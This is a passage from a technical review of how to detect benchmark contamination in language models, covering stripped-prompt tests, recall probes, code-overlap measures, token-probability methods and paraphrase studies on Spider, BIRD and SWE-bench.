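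Codex scored 60.2% on Spider-Realistic with its best prompt. Spider-Realistic changes only the wording of Spider's questions and keeps the same databases and gold queries. The result shows that Codex did not depend on the exact wording of Spider's questions, but it cannot rule out recall of the queries, since a model that had memorised them could still find the right one from a paraphrase. Rajkumar and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot account for the score because Spider-Realistic was not publicly available on GitHub in 2022, but its gold queries were already in Spider.

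The drop from 67.0% to 60.2% does not measure recall either, because harder questions alone can cause a drop of this size. RAT-SQL, a system built on BERT and trained on Spider's training file, fell from 72.3% to 62.1% between the same two test sets. BERT's own training text was books and Wikipedia, so RAT-SQL was almost certainly never trained on the development queries. Codex's smaller drop may mean that it handles paraphrases better, or that it had memorised some of the answers.

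Finally, Rajkumar and colleagues cite a study of Copilot, the coding assistant that GitHub built on Codex. GitHub (2021) examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to nearly 300 employees in their daily work, and found 41 clear recitations, or about one for every ten weeks of use by one person. GitHub counted an overlap with the training code only if it was at least 60 "words" long, including punctuation marks. By that count, the gold query for the Alton airport question has about a dozen words. Spider's gold queries average 16 to 18 tokens according to *Agentic-SQL Revisited*, so if Copilot had recited one in full, the filter would usually have discarded it. The study shows that long recitations were rare in ordinary programming, which is different from answering questions from a public benchmark.

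In the Copilot study, every recited passage appeared in at least ten files of the training data, and most appeared in more than a hundred. If Spider's answers were as rare on GitHub in 2021 as Rajkumar and colleagues believed, Codex is less likely to have memorised them. This reasoning does not apply to newer models, which were trained after the data had spread.

These arguments make it unlikely that Codex was reproducing memorised Spider data on a large scale, but some memorisation could still have inflated its 67% score.

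### When the schema works as a cue

The main weakness of the stripping test is that a schema both gives the model the names it needs and identifies the database. A question such as "How many are there?" could belong to many databases, but together with a distinctive set of tables it may match a single item in the training data. A model that had memorised this item would then fail without the schema and succeed with it, just as a model that reads the schema and reasons would.

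Feng and colleagues built an artificial dataset with this property. They started from a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They added a code letter to each sentence so that only the two letters together revealed the answer. For example, an A in the first sentence meant "follows" if the second contained B, "contradicts" if it contained F, and "neither" if it contained D. A model can do no better than chance on this data if it sees only one sentence, but with both it can get every answer right from the letters alone, without understanding either sentence.

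A milder version appears in the real dataset. A model that saw only the second sentence got 70.1% right. Adding only the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, although the noun would hardly help a human reader. So a model that fails on part of the input may still be using a trivial pattern in the full input. A score that depends on the schema therefore does not prove generalisation.

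An auditor can partly separate recall from query-building by adding a prompt that contains the question and the database's name but no tables or columns. The name can trigger recall but gives the model almost nothing from which to build a query. If accuracy jumps when the name is added, recall is the likely reason. Codex was never tested with this prompt, but a much later model was.

### Claude Opus 5.5 without a schema

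In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on four test sets, including KaggleDBQA, another public text-to-SQL benchmark. They gave the model only the question and the database name, with no schema and no access to the database. They counted how many queries returned the right result and how many matched the gold query word for word, ignoring spacing, quotation marks and letter case. For three of the test sets, they also ran the model as an agent that could inspect and query the database.

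| Test set | Questions | Correct without schema | Gold query word for word | Correct with the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Realistic | 508 | 94.7% | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 500 | 86.2% | 58.4% | not run |
| KaggleDBQA | 185 | 79.5% | 53.0% | 76.2% |
| Part of BIRD's training set | 348 | 79.3% | 48.3% | 80.2% |

Guessing cannot explain these results. Given reworded questions and a database name, Opus reproduced more than nine in ten of the gold queries for Spider-Realistic, including each dataset's alias conventions. Because those queries come from Spider, the result also refutes the claim that good performance on Spider-Realistic rules out memorisation. It is not evidence of what Codex had memorised four years earlier.

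Opus got about ten more Spider-Realistic questions right without the database than with it. This small difference may be chance, but it could also come from Spider's flawed gold queries, because scoring against them can favour a model that recites them over one that answers correctly.

The 94.7% does not measure how much of Opus's ordinary score comes from recall. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that success on partial input shows that a cue exists, not that models use it. Opus may recite when it has no database and work from the database when it has one. Copilot similarly recited mostly at the start of nearly empty files, where it had little context.

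The BIRD results suggest that Opus does the same. Without a schema, it matched the gold text on 58.4% of Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set. When it could query the databases, it matched the gold text on 20.9% of the full development set. Memon and colleagues also found that Opus's accuracy held up on databases with renamed tables and columns and on databases newer than its training data.

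Recall may still affect the answers Opus gives when it has a database. BIRD's developers have corrected the gold results of some questions. On 83 of these, Opus matched the old result 39 times and the corrected one 26 times, although it had also seen suggestions from a smaller model, which matched the corrected results more often than the old ones. With so few questions, neither model's tendency was statistically significant.

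### Stripped prompts in other code benchmarks

The same test gave a very different result for Codex on another benchmark. In *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues (2022) used 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a website for programming exercises. Codex solved 111 when given the full problem statement and no solved examples. The researchers then deleted the description of the input and output format from 100 problems that depend on a particular format, and Codex still solved 84. Some of these formats follow common conventions, so a model could guess part of them.

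Their harsher test makes the task harder to guess. For 88 problems whose first sentence does not state the task, they gave Codex only that sentence, and it solved 33. One of these prompts said only that a Dr. John Wesley had a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote the program HackerRank required, which calculates the average mark, and used the right input format. A single model can therefore show strong recall on one benchmark and little on another, so an auditor cannot use a reassuring result on Spider to judge recall on HackerRank.

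For SWE-bench Verified, removing information from the prompt means hiding the repository, the project's code that the model normally has to search and repair. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports an experiment in which models started with a task's ID and a few fragments of the issue. Human experts judged what the models recalled and could reveal more fragments. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled specific content from the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of memorisation because the 65% figure includes weaker signs, such as naming the affected file, which a model might manage from general knowledge of a popular project.

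*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the issue text without the repository and had it attempt nine tasks five times each. On two tasks from the web framework Django, the model produced an identical patch every time, and the patch fitted code it had not been shown and passed the tests. Song concludes that the model had memorised both patches. However, if an issue describes the fix in detail, a model can also produce the same patch every time by copying it from the prompt, so this possibility needs to be excluded.

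### When the prompt contains the solution

If the prompt contains the solution, the model can copy it without having memorised the answer or solving the problem. The stripping test can make this copying look like generalisation, because the score falls when the auditor removes the text that contains the solution. An auditor should therefore compare the prompt with the gold answer before interpreting a fall in the score.

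In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined patches written by GPT-4 running in SWE-Agent, a system that lets a language model search and edit a repository. On the full SWE-bench, 251 patches had passed all the tests. For 82 of them (32.7%), the issue or its comments already contained the solution. One issue for the mathematics library SymPy gave the exact code of the fix. The shares were almost the same on the benchmark's two smaller versions, with 18 of 54 successful patches on SWE-bench Lite and 37 of 112 on SWE-bench Verified.

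These are shares of the solved tasks, not of all tasks. *Agentless* (2024) reports that, across all 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, 4.3% of the descriptions contained the exact patch and another 9.7% gave the complete steps for the fix. If leaked solutions make a task easier, they should be more common among solved tasks than among all tasks. The two counts also differ because Aleithan and colleagues also counted solutions that appeared in the comments. In the *Agentless* count, a further 5.0% of the issues proposed a fix that differs from the real one, so copying from the prompt can also lower a model's score.

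Aleithan and colleagues' best-known result is a fall in the share of tasks solved from 12.47% to 3.97%, but leaked solutions account for only part of it. The lower figure also excludes 78 patches that passed because the tests were weak, and the higher one includes 35 patches for which the logs did not confirm that every test had passed. Removing only the 82 patches with leaked solutions from the 251 confirmed patches lowers the rate from 10.9% to 7.4%. Even this assumes the system would have failed all 82 tasks without the leak, which is probably too harsh.

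How much of this applies to a given score depends on the prompt. Aleithan and colleagues count solutions in the comments because SWE-bench supplies the comments to models as hints, but some evaluations leave them out. For example, the prompt in the SWE-bench Lite run in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) included the issue description but not the comments. Whether a leaked solution is a fault depends on what the score is meant to show. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts such material if the issues the system will face in practice are equally explicit. But a leaked solution changes the task if the score is meant to show that a model can work out fixes from ordinary bug reports.

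The text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD has a version of this problem because it supplies an expert-written hint with its questions. In one example, reproduced in *SQLens* (2025), the question is how many users have more than five badges, and the hint maps "more than 5 badges" to `Count(Name) > 5` and "user" to `UserId`. The hint thus gives the model the condition and a column name, which real users would seldom provide. A question-only test on BIRD has to remove the hint as well as the schema. Otherwise, the model may copy a correct column name from the hint and appear to have recalled it.

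## Asking the model to reproduce the test

An auditor may be able to make a model write out a test item it has stored. A recall probe is a prompt in which the auditor asks for parts of a test item that the prompt does not contain. The auditor compares the output with the original text, whether or not the output would work as an answer. Rajkumar and colleagues used one when they gave Codex fragments of `dev.sql` to see whether it would continue them.

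### Four probes and how to control for guessing

| Probe | Example | How a model could succeed by guessing | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a truncated item | Show the first half of a Spider question and ask for the rest | Many questions end predictably | Cut unseen questions at the same point |
| Fill in a masked part | Hide one column name in a schema | A table of pupils probably has a column for the grade | Hide columns in databases newer than the model |
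| Name the file to change | Give a bug report and the project's name, but no code | File names often follow from the feature | Use newer reports from the same project |
| Quote the answer from an item's ID | Ask for the gold patch of `django__django-11099` | Almost impossible, though the model may invent a patch | Ask for items newer than the model |

A correct answer is weak evidence of memorisation until the auditor knows how often the model would guess correctly, so every probe also needs to be run on unseen items. For example, a hypothetical model might correctly fill in 62% of the masked column names in Spider and 50% of those in new databases. Memorisation would then account for about 12 percentage points of the Spider score, provided that the new names are equally hard to guess. Ranaldi and colleagues used masked column names and a comparison set to test GPT-3.5 on Spider.

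An auditor needs to make the same number of attempts on each suspect item as on each unseen one. Trying 15 prompts on each suspect item and keeping the best result will produce more lucky hits than trying a single prompt on each unseen item. It also helps to ask for parts that nobody could work out, such as an internal ID number or a programmer's comment.

Completion probes often fail even on text that was certainly in the training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published all their training data. It measured how well each method could tell texts in that data from closely matched texts outside it. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a method ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is chance. A completion probe that names the dataset and gives the start of the text scored 0.49,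 as did a quiz in which the model has to pick the original from among altered versions.

Most of these texts appeared only a few times in the training data, whereas a popular benchmark may appear far more often. Even so, an auditor learns very little when a model fails to reproduce the test.

### Naming the file behind a bug report

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to name the file that needed fixing, given only the issue text and the project's name. They counted an answer as correct if the path exactly matched a file in the gold patch. They also scored the models on just the issues that contain no path or import statement, since some issues mention the path. OpenAI's o3 did best.

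| Source of the issues | o3, all issues | o3, issues without a path |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from three of the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Early issues from pandas and PyTorch | 52% | 46% |

On the old issues, o3 named the right file 70% of the time, compared with half the time on the newer ones. It presumably managed the newer ones because it knew how Django, SymPy and scikit-learn organise their code, so the evidence for recall is the 20-point gap rather than the 70% itself. All ten models showed such a gap, of 14 to 22 points when all issues are included.

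Part of the gap may come from OpenAI's reviewers removing tasks with unclear descriptions when they built SWE-bench Verified, since a clear description makes the file easier to name. This filtering cannot explain why o3 also did 13 points better on the other SWE-bench tasks than on the new issues. The mix of projects might explain it, because the new issues come from three projects and the SWE-bench tasks come from twelve.

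Liang and colleagues attribute the low scores on pandas and PyTorch to models knowing SWE-bench's projects unusually well. But they used the earliest issues they could find for pandas and PyTorch. If the files have moved since, a model that knows the current layout would give the wrong path.

They also tested recall of the code itself. They deleted the functions that the gold patch changes, gave the model the issue and the rest of the file, and asked it to write the missing functions. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in its output also occur in the corrected code. For Claude Opus 4, the share was 35.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.9% on other SWE-bench tasks and 18.3% on the newer tasks. Any correct function shares some text with the gold version, so again only the differences between the sets of tasks are informative.

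A comparison with the old, buggy code strengthens the result. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4's output shared more with the corrected functions (35.0%) than with the buggy ones (28.8%). On the newer tasks it shared slightly more with the buggy ones (20.3% against 18.3%), as expected of a model that had seen the project only before the fix.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. To look for contamination, OpenAI had one model interrogate others about every task in the benchmark:

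1. GPT-5, the prober, received a task's ID, description, gold patch and tests.
2. Over 15 turns it questioned a target model, which was GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could change the target's instructions, the question and even the opening words of the target's reply, and it could adapt to earlier answers.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the target had produced, on a scale from "none" to "strong".
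4. For each "strong" case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
5. OpenAI's staff read the "strong" examples that it published.

The check on the prober is essential because GPT-5 had access to the answer. If it mentions the file, the method and the purpose of the fix, the target may only have to guess one obvious line. OpenAI also chose target models that do not reason at length before answering, presumably so that they could not work out the patch.

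The published examples are one per target.

| Target and task | What the prober supplied | What the target produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, `django-11451` | The ID and part of the issue's title, about avoiding a database query when `username` is `None` | The file, the method and the new condition |
| Claude Opus 4.5, `astropy-13236` | The ID and a summary of the change | The file, the method, a comment and the four lines of code below it |
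| Gemini 3 Flash, `django-11099` | The ID | The gist of the issue, and the gold patch with its line numbers |

Gemini's answer is the strongest evidence of the three. Nothing in the prompt would have let the model work out the patch, yet it gave the new pattern for valid usernames and the exact position of the change in the file.

GPT-5.2's output is not quite the gold patch, although OpenAI describes it as exact. The new condition, `if username is None or password is None`, matches word for word, but GPT-5.2 put it too early in the method. The gold patch first checks whether the caller supplied the name under another field, such as `email`, and only then applies the condition. GPT-5.2's version would reject logins that supply the name that way. The model had clearly been exposed to the fix, but it did not reproduce a working patch.

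The gold patch deletes the lines that Claude Opus 4.5 quoted. They were in the astropy source code until the fix, so a model could have learned them from any older copy of the project. The quotation proves that the model had stored astropy's code, but not that it had seen the solution.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, `django-14725`, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the remark that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, which OpenAI takes as knowledge of Django's release notes. The model certainly used recall here, but it is less clear that this counts as contamination, because release notes are ordinary documentation and a model could learn the parameter's name from them without seeing the patch.

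OpenAI also reports evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, because they know details that the task description leaves out. It doesn't give solve rates for seen and unseen tasks, so readers can't calculate from the audit how much this inflates scores.

The audit also doesn't give a contamination rate. All three target models could reproduce a gold patch or details of the description for "certain tasks", but OpenAI doesn't say how many. The closest thing to a control is a run of the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a successor benchmark. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases there and no complete gold patch, but it published no counts for that run either. The staged experiment in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, another recall study of SWE-bench Verified, does give rates.

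Public lists of contaminated benchmarks have the same weakness. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* lists Spider for GPT-3.5 and HumanEval for GPT-4, but it counts any result above 0% as a contamination event.

### Overlap in ordinary answers

A model that can recite a patch on request may still solve the task by working from the code. An auditor can check this by comparing the answers the model gave in the test with the gold answers.

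Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, did so for 186 tasks in which an agent has to build a whole program from a written specification. The agent starts with an empty folder and has no internet access. Each task derives from a public GitHub project, so the model may have trained on the original code. They cut the generated code G and the original code R into overlapping windows of 12 tokens and computed

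overlap = (windows of G that also occur in R) / (all windows of G)

Three Claude models copied heavily on some tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks above 50% overlap | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |

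This comparison has no unseen set, but the other models serve as a partial control. Eight of the 13 never exceeded 34% overlap on any task, so the specification does not require code close to the original. An overlap of 98% in 12-token windows is therefore very hard to explain without recall.

The copying brought no clear advantage. Fable 5's solve rate was 0.6 percentage points lower on its high-overlap tasks than on the rest, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. Each high-overlap group had only 24 to 30 tasks, so differences of 10 points can easily arise by chance. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every hidden test, so a program that is 60% copied can still fail because of one missing feature. GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost as many tasks as the best Claude model while copying almost nothing.

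Reciting test solutions, even in full, doesn't show how much memorisation raised a model's score. If a model recites 40 of the 500 gold patches in SWE-bench Verified and uses them all, recall adds between 0 and 8 percentage points to its score, depending on how many of those 40 tasks it would have solved anyway.

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, used overlap to argue that a benchmark is largely clean. Their refactoring tasks ask the model to reorganise code without changing what it does. For each successful patch on these tasks, they divided the number of added lines it shares with the gold patch by the number of distinct added lines across both. The mean was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On tasks that ask for new tests, it was 0.08 to 0.11. They argue that verbatim recall would produce a cluster of patches near 1.

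A mean can hide such a cluster. If one patch in ten were a perfect copy and the others averaged 0.46, the mean would still be 0.51, so an auditor should ask for the full distribution. High overlap can also occur without memorisation on these tasks, because refactoring often moves existing lines that the model can copy from the project it is given. Raghavendra and colleagues say that the screen does not prove that there was no contamination.

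The central difficulty is judging how much overlap any good programmer would produce, and auditors deal with it in different ways. A script by SWE-bench (2025) checks whether a submitted patch contains the whole gold patch, and flags a system as suspicious if this happens on a high percentage of tasks. The script first removes comments, which keeps trivial differences from hiding a match but also discards some of the best evidence, since two programmers will hardly ever write the same comment, even if they write the same line of code.

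Anthropic uses a Claude model to compare each patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability of memorisation, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the company's report about Claude Mythos Preview. The model gives weight to distinctive comments and discounts overlap that any competent solver would produce. Raghavendra and colleagues report that Anthropic excluded the tasks it had flagged from its headline SWE-bench scores for Claude Opus 4.7. Excluding them does not necessarily give the score the model would have achieved without memorisation.

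### Solving the same task several times

A stored patch should come out the same every time, while a model that works out a fix should vary from one attempt to the next. Song therefore ran the five attempts at each task in separate sessions with no shared history, and gave each task a contamination score:

score = 0.5 × g + 0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.2 × (1 − s)

where g is the average similarity to the gold patch, d is the variation among the five patches, and s is the spread of their similarity to the gold patch. A score of 0.6 or more counts as contaminated.

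The two Django tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 gave identical patches scored 1.00 and 0.96. The model answered both in about five seconds without any analysis, whereas most other tasks took it 17 to 21 seconds. On a third task, `astropy-7606`, it also wrote nearly the same patch every time, but that patch differed from the gold patch and did not fit the code. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion.

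Song reports a perfect separation between contaminated and clean tasks, but this is circular because the contaminated group consists of the tasks that the method flagged. The separation is weaker with the labels assigned before the experiment, since `astropy-13236`, one of the three suspected tasks, scored 0.51, while one of the three control tasks scored 0.53.

The model could also have copied the fix from the prompt, since the public issues behind the two Django tasks both propose it in code. To rule this out, an auditor could delete the proposed code from the issues and rerun the sessions, or use newer issues with equally simple fixes as controls.

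Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted the old code for the task `astropy-13236` to OpenAI's prober. Opus 4.6 wrote five different patches for the same task, and Song concludes that the suspicion was a false positive for the newer model. But Opus 4.6 might also be able to quote the code if asked, and not have relied on it when solving the task.

### Tests based on token probabilities

Researchers can also look for traces of training without asking the model to recite anything. A language model assigns a probability to every token, given the tokens before it, and training on a text raises the probabilities of that text's tokens. The best-known measure of this kind is Min-K% Prob. The auditor feeds the model a text, picks out the k% of tokens to which it gives the lowest probabilities (20%, for example), and averages their logarithms:

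Min-K% = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E

Here E is the set of least likely tokens. Unseen text usually contains a few unexpected tokens that lower this average. For example, in Spider's faulty condition `BETWEEN 160000 AND 90000`, a model should give the second number a very low probability unless it has memorised the query.

The auditor needs the model's probabilities for a text the auditor chooses. Anyone can compute these for a model with downloadable weights, but Liang and colleagues point out that methods that rely on them do not work on commercial models, which do not expose the necessary data.

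The tests are weak even when the access they need is available. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.66. The best method, at 0.68, was a much older one that compares how improbable a text is under the model with the text's size after ordinary file compression. An AUC of 0.66 means that, given one seen and one unseen text, the test correctly picks the seen one about two times in three, which is far too unreliable to judge a single item.

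The results depend heavily on the kind of text. The better methods averaged 0.59 on Python code and 0.64 on Java, but 0.88 on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Spider might resemble GSM8K more than code from GitHub, since both are sets of short problems that people wrote for a purpose, but nobody has shown this for SQL.

Averaging over a thousand items would make even a weak signal visible, but the choice of unseen items then becomes critical. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups of texts for quality, date and vocabulary, the AUC changed by 0.42 for one method and by up to 0.23 for Min-K%, in either direction. If an auditor compared Spider with a newer benchmark in a different style, the test might detect the difference in style rather than whether the model was trained on Spider.

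Oren, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid this problem by comparing the test set with itself. Their order test has three steps:

1. Compute the probability that the model gives to the whole test file in its published order.
2. Shuffle the items many times and compute the probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count how often a shuffled version is at least as probable as the published one.

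If the model has never seen the file and the items have no natural order, the published order is no more likely than a random shuffle to receive the highest probability from the model. The chance that it receives a higher probability than all of 999 random shuffles is then 1 in 1,000. Oren and colleagues report that this method can detect test sets of about 1,000 items that occur only a few times in the training data, even with a model of 1.4 billion parameters.

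The order test doesn't need an unseen set, but it detects only training on the items in their original order. It would miss a model that trained on them in another order, or on separate copies scattered over many pages. Spider also violates the test's assumption about order. Its development file groups questions by database and usually puts two wordings of the same question side by side. Any language model will assign that arrangement a higher probability than a random shuffle, whether or not it trained on the file. An auditor could instead shuffle whole databases and keep the order within each one, but with only 20 databases the test would lose much of its power.

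### Whether reinforcement learning hides the signal

Recent models go through long phases of reinforcement learning, which can teach them a test's answers without showing them the gold text. Measures such as Min-K% are designed to detect traces of that text.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen2-7B, a small open model. They trained the model on 64 questions from MATH-500, a mathematics test, and kept another 64 unseen. After two passes of fine-tuning on the written solutions, Min-K% separated the training questions from the unseen ones with an AUC of 0.92. After reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on the final answer and its format, the AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

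The exposure did affect accuracy. Before the reinforcement learning, the model answered 14.1% of the training questions and 13.2% of the unseen ones correctly. Afterwards it answered 17.0% and 8.8% correctly. More than half of the new gap comes from the fall on the unseen questions. With 64 questions in each group, the true gap could be from 1 to 16 points. The experiment is small and did not involve SQL, but a reward for returning the right rows would work in the same way.

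Reinforcement learning can also hide contamination from an earlier training stage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six mathematics and science tests, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then applied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on clean questions only. Three probability-based measures, including Min-K%, had an average AUC of 0.73 after fine-tuning. GRPO lowered their AUCs by 14 to 17 points, and with more training they came close to chance.

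Most of the score inflation from contamination remained after GRPO. Wang and colleagues put it at 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model after GRPO with a clean model that had no GRPO. The right comparison is with the clean model given the same GRPO training, which scored 40.5% against the contaminated model's 45.6%, a difference of about 5 points. Without GRPO on either model, the difference was 8.8 points.

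The proposed explanation for the fading signal is clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move the model. Without clipping, the AUC of one measure fell by 2 points instead of 14. More fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination, so forgetting the test does not explain the loss of signal.

Wang and colleagues also contaminated models that had already learned to reason at length, using a final round of fine-tuning on test questions with worked solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 48.4% to 60.1% on the six tests. Part of that rise may be ordinary learning, since they did not train a comparison model on the same amount of clean material. Almost every detection method stayed near chance, and a probe for verbatim recall reached an AUC of 0.50. The contaminated models had also become more confident about unseen questions of the same kind, so the methods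 had little difference to detect. A model can therefore fail to reproduce the benchmark in every test in this section even if training on it raised the model's score.

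## Rewording questions and renaming code

An auditor who cannot get a model to recite a test can change the test's wording or names, keep the correct behaviour the same, and see whether the score holds. For example, "How many singers do we have?" might become "How many singers are recorded in the database?" Building a query from the schema is the same task with either wording, but a model that has learned to connect the first wording with a stored query may not recognise the second. A fall in the score is therefore a possible sign of recall, and the auditor can check for it without access to the training data or token probabilities.

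Scores can also fall because the new version is harder, less clear or wrong. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, report a large drop of this kind on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible ending for a short passage. Clean models scored about 21 points lower after rewording, and models deliberately trained on test items lost about as much. HellaSwag's wrong endings are meant to mislead, and rewording them made the items harder for every model.

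### Difference in differences

To separate recall from the difficulty of the rewrite, an auditor can make the same change to a test that the model cannot have seen, and subtract one drop from the other:

drop(T) = accuracy on the original version of T − accuracy on the rewritten version of T

difference in differences = drop(suspect benchmark) − drop(unseen set)

Suppose rewording lowers a model's score on Spider from 80% to 68%, and its score on a set of new questions from 70% to 62%. The difference in differences is 12 − 8, or 4 points. The other 8 points of the Spider drop probably come from the rewording itself.

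The subtraction assumes that the change would have lowered the score on both sets by the same number of points if the model had recalled nothing. That is doubtful when one set is much harder, because a model that solves few items can lose only a few. The auditor should then also compare the share of solved items lost on each set.

*None of the Others* (2025) tested a change to multiple-choice questions that was meant to stop models from relying on memorised answers. The change cut scores on MMLU, a public test, by an average of 56.85%, and scores on a private exam by 49.78%. Most of the MMLU drop, which looks like the loss of memorised answers, therefore also appears on questions the models had probably never seen.

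An auditor can use a clean model in place of the unseen set, subtracting its drop on the same benchmark from the tested model's drop. Xiao and Cheng did this with results from Llama 2 models that Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev had fine-tuned for *ConStat* (2024). After the subtraction, models trained on the test items still showed an average drop of 18.7 points, while two models trained only on the benchmarks' ordinary training data showed a gain of 1.2 points. For Spider, the difficulty would be finding a recent model that is both capable and certainly clean.

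De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, provide the numbers to calculate a difference in differences on code. They took faulty Java functions from an older set of bugs, Defects4J, and a newer one, GitBug-Java. They then rewrote the functions without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables, turning `for` loops into `while` loops and nesting one condition inside another. Each model made ten attempts to repair each version, original and rewritten.

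| Model | Drop on Defects4J (points) | Drop on GitBug-Java (points) | Difference in differences | GitBug-Java bugs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.9 | −0.3 | 5.2 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | −1.8 | 5.8 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.8 | 8.7 | −2.9 | 15 |

The results for two of the models are consistent with memorisation and those for the third contradict it, but each comparison includes only 15 to 37 newer bugs, so none of these differences is strong evidence. The models may also have seen some of the newer bugs in training, because the bugs date from January to October 2023 and De Koning and colleagues put the end of the models' training data at October or November of that year.

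De Koning and colleagues kept only the bugs that a model had fixed at least once in their original form, which also makes the score appear to drop on the rewritten versions. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt, in either version. In ten attempts at the original, it has about a 40% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds, the bug is included in the comparison, and its average success rate on the original is then about 12.5%. The average on the rewritten version is still 5%, so the score appears to fall by 7.5 points even though both versions are equally hard for the model. An auditor can avoid this by using one batch of attempts to choose the items and a fresh batch to measure the drop.

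### How SPENCE measures sensitivity to rewording

For text-to-SQL, the most detailed rewording study is by Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *SPENCE*. They used the development sets of Spider, BIRD and two conversational benchmarks, SParC and CoSQL. Their procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-5 received a database schema and a gold query, and wrote ten questions that the query would answer. In the conversational benchmarks, only the last question of each conversation changed.
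2. A parser turned every question into a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two questions is their tree edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one tree into the other.
3. Safarzadeh and colleagues ranked the ten paraphrases of each question from 1 (closest to the original) to 10 (furthest away).
4. They discarded paraphrases whose meaning seemed to have drifted, using an automatic similarity score and a threshold that they chose by hand.
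5. Six models answered the original questions and the paraphrases. At each rank, Safarzadeh and colleagues compared execution accuracy on the paraphrases with execution accuracy on the originals of the same questions.

In the singer example, replacing "do" with "are" is a substitution, dropping "we" is a deletion and adding "database" is an insertion. The ranks are relative to each question. For one BIRD question, the distance (scaled for length) was 0.44 at rank 1 and 0.64 at rank 10, so even the closest paraphrase was a considerable rewrite.

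Safarzadeh and colleagues then summarised each model's results on each benchmark with Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another:

τ = (n_c − n_d) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of ranks. The number of concordant pairs of ranks, where accuracy is better at the higher rank, is n_c, and the number of discordant pairs, where it is worse, is n_d. A τ of −1 means accuracy falls at every step up in rank, and 0 means it has no overall trend.

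Suppose there are five ranks and that accuracy changes by −2, −5, −4, −8 and −11 points compared with the originals. Five ranks make ten pairs. Accuracy is lower at the higher rank in every pair except the second and third ranks, where the change goes from −5 to −4. So τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8.

The averages over the six models follow the order in which the benchmarks came out.

| Benchmark | Release | Mean τ | Change in accuracy |
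|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 | Falls from rank 1; down by 10 to 15 points or more at ranks 8 to 10 for every model |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 | Steady or slightly up until rank 3, then falls; down by more than 10 to 15 points for some models |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 | Slight gains at first, falls from about rank 6; smaller losses than on Spider |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 | Close to zero, with small scattered losses |

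On Spider, Llama 3.1 405B had a τ of −0.96, so only one of its 45 pairs of ranks went against the trend. All 18 results on the three older benchmarks were clearly below zero, compared with only one of six on BIRD.

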